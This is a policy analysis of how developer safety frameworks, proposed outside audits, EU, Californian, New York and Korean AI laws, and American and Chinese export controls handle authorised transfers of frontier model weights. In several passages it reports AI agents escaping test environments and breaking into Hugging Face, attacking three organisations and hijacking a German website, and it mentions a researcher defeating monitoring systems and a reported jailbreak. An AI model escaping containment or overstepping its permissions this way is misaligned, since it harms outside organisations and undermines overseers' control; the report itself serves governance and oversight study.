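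The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other.

One criterion is whether a developer justifies the kinds of risk it excludes. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. OpenAI and Meta list the conditions a risk must meet to be included, but they do not explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and models that copy themselves on the grounds that research on these risks is still immature, but it scored no more than 10%.

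This criterion concerns categories of harm, such as cyberattacks or manipulation, so a developer could fully meet it without mentioning where its weights are or who else holds them. To extend it to movement across borders, one could ask developers for a sentence or two on each table row marked "not stated". A developer might write, for instance, that it keeps weights only in its own data centres and so doesn't assess customers' sites. Outsiders could then hold the company to that statement.

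The researchers graded what companies had written down, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal that they describe as an aspirational benchmark. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for an outdated version of its policy, which the company completely rewrote in February 2026.

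In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether an outsider would know what had changed in such a rewrite. He compared twelve pairs of successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, he checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

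In the eight pairs for which the company had published an account, 64% of 392 material changes failed this test. About half of those failures were partial, because the company had mentioned the general kind of commitment, for example by saying that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, but the reader would still have had to find the actual change. The company did not mention the rest, 30% of all the changes, even in general terms.

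Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, with 70% of weakenings failing the stricter test, compared to 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

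One of his examples concerns the security of weights. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document but did not say so when it explained the revision. Anyone following how Anthropic protects its models would have had to compare the documents to find this out. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions showing every edit for most of its revisions, which is more than the other developers do, but it did not publish one for this revision.

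The main weakness of the study is that Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it. When he had two other versions of Claude code a sample, they agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Either way, an assessor who wants to know whether a company has a rule about foreign sites should check the current text, its companion documents and the previous version.

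### What outside assessors would add

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. They send the model tasks and study its answers, but see little of the company that developed it. Two proposals from 2026 would give evaluators more access inside these companies.

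The broader proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk that audits should cover: misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, social harms such as addiction, and information security, which includes model theft. The auditors could read the company's internal records and interview its staff. The proposal concerns closed-weight models, so it leaves out open release.

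How much an auditor could say about cross-border movement would depend on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and also examine risks across the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. So for now, an auditor trying to locate every copy of a model would have to take the company's word for at least some of the locations.

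The most useful part of the proposal for this question may be that an audit's findings would come with the assumptions they depend on, and would lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. For example, an auditor could include the assumption that the weights are held only at certain sites the developer controls. If the developer then gave a copy to a customer, the finding would lapse without any argument about whether the transfer was important enough to reopen the audit. Brundage and colleagues don't give this example, and the events they name as reasons for a new review are releases and serious incidents.

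Charnock and colleagues make a narrower proposal, in which independent evaluators would work continuously inside a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), what limits it puts on those agents, and whether its models have dangerous tendencies. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

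Charnock and colleagues list the protection of model weights only among the areas that embedded assessments could cover later. Unlike most developers, they explain their choice. Companies increasingly rely on AI agents for their own research, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators have also shown that they can do this kind of assessment. In March 2026 one person from the research organisation METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

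### Are there good reasons to leave movement out?

Lack of access partly explains the omission. Evaluators who test a model through an interface don't learn where it is running. Even those who work on site may have limited access. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

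Outside evaluators' limited access can't explain the gaps in developers' own frameworks. A developer should know which data centres it rents and which customers have copies of its weights, and it could consider those facts in its risk assessment without giving outsiders access.

A more practical difficulty is that these assessments require different kinds of expertise. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help a novice grow a virus may not know whether a data centre is secure, and neither a biologist nor a security engineer is likely to know what a foreign government can legally demand. Both proposals for outside scrutiny address this by involving several organisations with different skills.

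OpenAI already uses some of the necessary experts. Outside auditors check its security controls against established standards, and specialists try to break into its systems. Their findings could go to the people who assess a model's risks, along with a note of which sites the checks covered. Because the work can be divided this way, the shortage of expertise doesn't justify leaving part of it undone.

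Evaluators who have only a few days or weeks with a model before its release also lack the time to inspect data centres on three continents, and any inspection would leave less time for testing the model. Charnock and colleagues also count the time required of the developer's staff as a burden. Asking the developer for a list of sites and holders would take much less effort than inspecting them, though, and would at least show which ones deserved a closer look.

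More time before release wouldn't solve the problem, because many transfers happen afterwards. An evaluator could spend a year on a model and still know nothing about the customer who receives a copy the month after. Assessing that customer requires another review when the transfer happens. Charnock and colleagues want material changes to prompt targeted investigations, and a new holder of the weights could reasonably count as a material change.

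Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. A list of every building that holds a copy of a frontier model would be very useful to a thief, and customers may not want anyone to know that they have a copy. These are good reasons not to publish the list, but weaker reasons not to show it to an assessor, who could read it on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

Anthropic already gives the public a redacted Risk Report and at least 200 employees the full text. When the company holds a full external review, the reviewers collectively see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. The same arrangement could work for a list of sites, with a public statement saying that reviewers had seen the list and whether it changed their view of the risk.

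Each additional reader could still leak information, and companies seem to be getting more cautious. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It then narrowed the group because some information relevant to its risk assessment had become too sensitive to share so widely. The locations of its weights might well be that sensitive, in which case only a few reviewers should see them.

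An evaluator could also decide that other dangers are more pressing. Agents have broken out of test environments at several companies, whereas no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. It is reasonable for an evaluator with limited staff to examine the agents first. This argument is less convincing for a developer that already reviews its models every few months, since it could add a line about where copies of the weights are held with very little extra work.

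## What do laws on frontier AI require to be assessed?

Suppose a Californian developer signs a contract with a company in Munich and copies the weights of its best model onto that company's servers. A law could require the developer to secure the weights against theft in transit and at either end, to report any theft, or to assess, before the copy leaves, how the risk changes once the Munich company holds it. People easily confuse these duties because all three concern weights leaving a developer's machines. But a developer could fulfil the first two while selling copies to any customer, without assessing how each sale changes the risk.

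Laws on frontier AI commonly deal with security and theft. They rarely deal with authorised transfers, although the European Union's rules come close.

### When EU law covers a model built abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Most frontier models come from outside the EU, so the Act would achieve little if it covered only European developers.

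Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can place a model on the market by offering it through an online interface, publishing the weights for download or copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure, among other ways. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

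So the Act applies when a model reaches the EU market, whether customers use hosted access or their own copy. A developer whose weights never leave Virginia comes under the Act when it sells access to someone in Munich. A developer that stores its weights in Frankfurt but serves only customers in Brazil probably doesn't, unless it also uses the model internally in one of the ways just described.

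A provider can also place a model on the EU market only once, because the Act defines this as making the model available there for the first time. The copy therefore brings the model under the Act if the Munich company is the developer's first European customer. If Europeans can already use the model online, the Act already applies and the copy has no special legal status.

A model can also reach the EU indirectly. Suppose the Californian developer supplies the model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission would normally still treat the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the Singaporean company takes on the provider's duties. A developer that relies on this exception therefore has a legal reason to care where its customers send the model, but not to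 assess how dangerous it would be there.

### A threshold that counts computing, wherever it happens

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models in particular. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetical steps that chips perform. The Commission can also designate other models.

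A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider reports its estimate of the compute used, to two significant figures, and how it made the estimate. Since the total is cumulative, a developer that does half the training in Texas and half in Abu Dhabi reports the same figure as one that does it all in Texas. The guidelines do not list chip location among the details to include.

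A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but not by pointing to its safeguards. This rule is sensible because a new holder of the model may remove them.

The threshold, which was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in July 2026, may now be too low. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, and warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

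The amount of computing used also determines who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. Under the Commission's rough test, a customer becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training the Californian model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the Munich company would become responsible for assessing its modified version only if the modification took more than 10²⁵ operations.

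Removing safeguards takes far less compute than that, as the experiment on Llama 2 showed. The Commission could still argue that such a change makes the customer a provider, since its underlying criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But it justifies the one-third figure by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Californian developer would then have to consider in its own assessment what the Munich company might do to the model.

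### What providers must assess

The Act itself describes the assessment only in general terms. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The risks may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should test a model, particularly before first placing it on the market, and continue to assess the risks afterwards.

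The details are in the Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and one of them, Zacherl, maintains an unofficial copy, *Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It identifies how harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and the Code names further training as one suitable technique for doing so. A provider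 that intends to hand over weights therefore has good reason to test what the recipient could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The assessment extends well beyond test scores. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes:

- how the provider releases and distributes the model;
- how easily someone could remove its safeguards;
- how easily someone could steal it;
- weak security in the infrastructure;
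- the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it.

Most of these could change when the Munich company receives its copy. The Code also tells signatories to consider the computing power available to run the model, which could matter if a customer has many chips. So an assessor who follows the Code has plenty of reasons to consider a transfer, even though the Code does not mention borders.

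### The register of locations

One security measure comes closer to covering where weights are. Signatories should keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store a model's weights, so that they can account for every copy. They should also set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and inspect data centres for unauthorised people and equipment. A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

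Developers that follow this part of the Code should therefore already have the list of sites that an assessor would need. But the register is a security tool, and the Code does not set different rules for different countries or require signatories to send the register to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Signatories must describe their security measures to the AI Office, so it would learn that the register exists, but not necessarily what is in it.

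It is also unclear whether the register has to include customers' copies. The measure covers "unreleased" weights, but the Code doesn't define that term. Elsewhere the Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish them for download or securely delete them. A customer's copy in Munich that no one else can download would be unreleased in that sense, so it should arguably be on the register.

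Signatories choose which attackers to defend against, but they must include insiders and a capable criminal group. The Code describes this group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access, which is close to the third of RAND's five levels. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect. If a hostile intelligence service could easily reach a new site, a signatory could hardly leave that service out.

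These security duties end once a model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model for free. But AISI estimates that open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so the duties might not last long for a model that its developer has stopped improving.

### When a transfer requires a new assessment

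Each signatory must give the AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and identifies the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must carry out a new assessment and update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or if something else seriously undermines the explanation, such as a material change in how people use the model.

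This is the closest EU rules come to a duty to assess an authorised transfer. Suppose the Californian developer considers its model acceptable because it can monitor every user and close any account. It can easily foresee that giving someone a copy would undermine that reasoning, so it ought to list such a transfer among the conditions. The Munich contract would then require a new assessment.

However, the duty has weaknesses. The developer decides whether a transfer would undermine its reasoning, and a hopeful developer may decide that it wouldn't. The assessment may also come too late. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before the changed version reaches the market. But giving an unchanged model to a new holder is not a change to the model, so the developer only has to update its report within a reasonable time after learning of the reason to do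 so. The weights could be in Munich for weeks before anyone finished assessing the move, and by then the developer might be unable to get them back.

Providers must also provide an update at least every six months for their most capable models, but they can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. "Affordances" roughly means what a model's setting allows it to do, including its access to tools and computing power. It isn't obvious that a new holder alone would count as a change.

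Signatories must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American developer could therefore have to withhold details about a sensitive site or customer, even if those details explained why it considered the risk acceptable.

### Theft is reportable, but a sale is not

If someone steals a model's weights, a signatory normally has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

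The Code defines "exfiltration", its term for theft, as access to or transfer of weights from secure storage by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor". A customer with a contract is authorised, so the Californian developer wouldn't have to report the sale. If the Munich company then breached the contract by passing the weights to someone else, that could well be exfiltration, but the time limit for reporting it would start only when the developer found out.

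A regulator that relied on incident reports alone would therefore know about a stolen copy but might not know about a hundred copies the developer had sold. Although the stolen copy may well be more dangerous, the sold copies might be less well guarded, and the regulator would have little idea where a later theft was likely.

### Training data and copyright

The Act is most explicit about the location of anything to do with training in its treatment of copyright, where the location should not matter. Providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders forbid the use of their work for data mining. Under *Recital 106*, this requirement applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whichever country the training took place in.

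The requirement is meant to keep competition fair. Without it, a developer could train its model in a country with weak copyright rules, sell it in Europe and undercut rivals that had followed European rules.

Critics object that copyright is territorial, meaning that whether copying is legal normally depends on the law of the country where it happens. If a company copied a French novel in a Texan data centre, it is hard to see how French or EU law could have forbidden it. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes this gap as the central issue in a wider dispute about AI training. A recital also only explains a law's purpose, and the binding duty in Article 53 of the Act does not mention where training took place.

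One possible answer is that the Act sets a condition for selling the finished model in Europe and doesn't make the copying in Texas illegal, much as a country can refuse to admit cars with inadequate brakes wherever they were built. The condition may also be narrower than it appears. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that the recital refers to the copyright policy, not to the separate duty to publish a summary of the training content.

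Neither duty has much to do with the safety risks of moving data. A provider could follow every European rule on copyright and still send its virology papers to a laboratory abroad, because the rules concern how it obtained the material and what it tells the public. The Code goes a little further by directing signatories to check training data for signs of tampering. Those checks would catch some corrupted datasets that a provider acquires, but they would not reveal who had received a copy of its data.

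### Does the Act cover models that escape from tests?

The incidents of summer 2026 raised the question of whether the Act's duties apply before a model is on sale. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and soon afterwards Anthropic disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

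The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models days later, on 2 August. It was also adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Its first regulatory step under the Act was to send information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In September, OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents had taken over a German website earlier in the year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026).

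After its scientific advisers met on 9 October, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, but formal proceedings had not begun by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies could be fined up to 3% of annual sales.

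Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider places a model on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act can't apply to models still in testing. Lawmakers included this exclusion because they did not want the Act to hold back research (EU AI Act, recital 25).

A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during the test itself but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading makes practical sense, since an attack does a company the same harm whether or not the model is on sale, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. Article 2 does say that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase most naturally describes a test that someone meant to run in the real world, and OpenAI did not plan to test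 its agents on Hugging Face.

The Commission may have a better argument if a company was testing a version of a model that it already sold. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes all later development by the provider, which must assess the risks throughout. The Act could then have already applied to the models the companies were testing, and the escapes could show that they had assessed the risks of their own research badly. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible failure in similar terms. This argument would not apply to a completely new model that had never been on the market.

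A related dispute concerns models that companies use only in-house. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers them. He argues that it usually should, unless a company develops and uses the model solely for scientific research. But he also thinks testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act, which supports the companies' position more than the Commission's.

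The outcome will also affect transfers, because developers may copy an unreleased model to a foreign data centre to test it or train it further. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the Act would not require anyone to assess that copy at the time, even though thieves may want unreleased models most.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same threshold. Under the law, the risk can come from storing a model as well as from developing,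 using or deploying it.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's law does. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

A developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It sets its own standard but must follow what it publishes. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, in which case the developer normally has 15 days to report it. Theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't trigger this duty, whereas under the EU's Code theft alone is enough to require a report.

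SB 53 also defines deployment broadly, to include making a model available to someone else for copying or modification. The Munich contract would therefore count as deployment. When a large developer deploys a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. So if the Munich company were the model's first user, the developer would have to publish the report by the time it handed over the weights.

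As in the EU, the gap appears with the second customer. If the public could already use the same model online, the Munich copy would not be a new model, and the developer wouldn't have to produce another report. The developer must still explain in its framework how it reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model. It could promise to repeat that review for every customer that receives weights, and that promise would be legally binding, but it doesn't have to promise this.

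New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version broadly matches that law in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The main difference for theft is that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but moving a model from New York to another country does not by itself require a new assessment.

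### Federal proposals and South Korea

The United States has no comparable federal law. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days that centres on models' cyber capability. Assessing that capability does not in itself cover who will hold the weights. The order is separate from the Commerce Department's export restrictions on Anthropic's models that month.

Members of Congress have put forward stronger proposals, but as of 4 December 2026 none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. All three main proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. They differ in when and how the government would intervene:

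- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

Approval before release, as Schiff proposes, would be well timed for assessing the first customer. It would help with later transfers only if it set conditions on who may hold the weights, or if each new holder needed a new approval. Evaluators inside a company could notice a transfer whenever it happened, but they would need authority to delay it. Liability gives the developer a reason to investigate a customer even if no regulator asks. That reason is weaker if the developer can argue that the customer's changes to the model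 caused the harm.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its safety duties. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for managing safety incidents. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It has no separate rules about weights, so an assessment of a weight transfer would have to come under the general duty to assess risks.

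### Which laws cover an authorised transfer?

| Law | Securing weights | Reporting theft | Assessing an authorised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required, with detailed measures in the Code | Within five days | Not named; required if the transfer undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish their practices and follow them | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | Not named; required in effect if the transfer is a new model's first deployment |
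| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California, but within 72 hours | Similar to California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No separate rule | No separate rule | Not named; general duty to assess risks |

None of these laws makes a developer assess every authorised transfer of weights, within a country or across a border. The EU's rules could cover most of the dangerous transfers if developers described honestly what their safety arguments depend on. Making this explicit would take only a small amendment, because the Code already gives examples of events that require an updated report, and a new holder of the weights could be added to them. The Code's chairs recommended reviewing the text about every two years, so the first review would be due in 2027.

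Lawmakers may have had good reasons not to require developers to reassess a model whenever someone new gets access to it. They wrote these laws mainly for companies that sell access to models on their own servers, and reassessing a model for every new user of an online service would be absurd. The duty would be much less of a burden if it applied only to new holders of the weights, since a developer of closed models is likely to have few such holders.

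## How do American and Chinese export controls judge the movement of models?

Safety laws mostly let a developer decide whether a transfer of weights needs a new assessment, but under export controls a government decides whether an item may leave the country. To send a listed item abroad, a company applies for a licence and tells officials who will receive the item and for what purpose. The officials can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions.

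Export officials therefore already consider where a model is going and who will hold it, which most safety evaluations ignore. They may not know much about the model itself.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the country's export control list for the first time. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the department justified it by citing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and human rights abuses.

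The rule covered the weights of a closed model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that President Biden had already used in a 2023 executive order, as the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) notes. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. The EU's Code of Practice similarly ends its security duties for a model once a better one is free to download.

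The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, which faced few restrictions;
- countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, which could get almost nothing;
- everyone else, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, which faced national caps on chips and needed permission for much of what they wanted.

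A company's headquarters counted as well as its address, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany did not get German treatment.

A company from the first group could get general permission to build data centres in the third group only if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. Its sites also had to meet the security standard that the American government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data.

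The rule therefore treated location as part of the risk, which the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not do explicitly. A developer might have needed a licence to send weights to a company in Abu Dhabi but not to one in Munich, and the security of the building could also affect whether it needed one. But no part of the test for weights was based on what a model could do, so a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations was on the list even if it had shown no dangerous ability in any evaluation.

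Industry objected mainly to the controls on chips. FedScoop quotes the head of a technology trade association, who feared the controls would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology, and an Nvidia executive, who complained that they covered hardware already common in gaming computers. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration is not enforcing its predecessor's controls on models.

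### Chips and rented computing since then

Older controls on chips remained in force, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of some chips less advanced than Blackwell, such as Nvidia's H200. The controls have needed repeated fixes. McGuire's interview, recorded in June 2026, covers an emergency fix for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries and a gap involving chip foundries that was still open.

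The rules on renting chips are much looser, because no chip crosses a border. In guidance from May 2025, the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer from China or another embargoed country would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company would not normally need one to rent chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot. Because the requirement depends on what the cloud company knows, one that asks its customers few questions is also less likely to trigger it.

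### The order against Anthropic

After the Diffusion Rule, the United States enforced no export control list that covered model weights, but the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model without one.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone.

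A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Later in July, National Law Review still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved American institutions.

None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. Companies can usually read a published rule, and often comment on it, before it takes effect. Here the affected customers learned of the order when the models stopped working. At a G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States could switch models off overnight, it would damage the American companies as well as the economies that relied on them.

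The letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American controls on civilian technology, and on rules that let the department require a licence when it sees a risk that something will end up with a foreign military intelligence service. It is harder to see how these rules justify requiring a licence for a Canadian nurse in Ohio than for a suspicious buyer in a hostile country.

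The department used the idea of a "deemed export" to cover the nurse's case. This idea treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's country. McGuire says the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this principle because it worried about the effect on American business. AI companies that employ foreign engineers have an obvious reason to share that worry.

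### What prompted it?

The public accounts disagree. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), written three days after the letter, reports that the government acted after another company told officials it had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. ChinaTalk's hosts say it was Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who called the officials. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other models on the market would do the same things. At least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak.

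In another account, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer cautions that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. In the first days after the order, nearly everything known about it was second-hand, often from people with an interest in how others understood it.

The two explanations would call for different remedies. If the worry was a jailbreak, the natural response is to repair the safeguard for everyone, because a jailbreak works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one, and sorting users by nationality doesn't fix it. If the worry was a Chinese group, nationality is at least relevant, but Anthropic has said that distillers used thousands of fraudulent accounts that appeared to be in other countries. Fable's return with additional safeguards fits the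 jailbreak explanation better, though officials could have had both worries.

### Is hosted access an export?

The order was based on the assumption that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export. Before June 2026, companies had good reason to think otherwise, because the Commerce Department had told them in advisory opinions going back to 2009 that selling computing or software as an online service is not in itself an export of the machines or programs behind it.

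The department's defenders can reply that American export law has covered intangible things for decades. It applies to source code and unpublished technical data even when they are sent by email. Some rules on military intelligence also restrict services by Americans, even if nothing is shipped. A large customer can also use distillation to get something closer to the technology than a few answers would provide.

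Hoefer finds the order hard to reconcile with export law, which developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. If anyone can query a model at any time, the export might be the weights, the act of producing an answer or the capability in general, and the law has no settled way to decide which. The distillation argument would fit an order that limited the number or kind of queries, but it fits badly with one that bars foreigners from making any queries at all.

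The order ended after 18 days without resolving this. Hoefer expects such episodes to become policy anyway, because each enforcement decision sets a precedent, and the precedents can eventually function as a rule that nobody proposed. A developer that signs a contract with a foreign customer today has to allow for the possibility of another letter, and has no published test it could use to avoid one.

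### China's draft list

China has been more explicit about what it would restrict. Since 2001 its Commerce Ministry has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministry added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. In July 2026 the ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on transferring weights and training data overseas, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

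Then, on 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

The entry on large models covers their core technology, which includes weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets at least one of three conditions:

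- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

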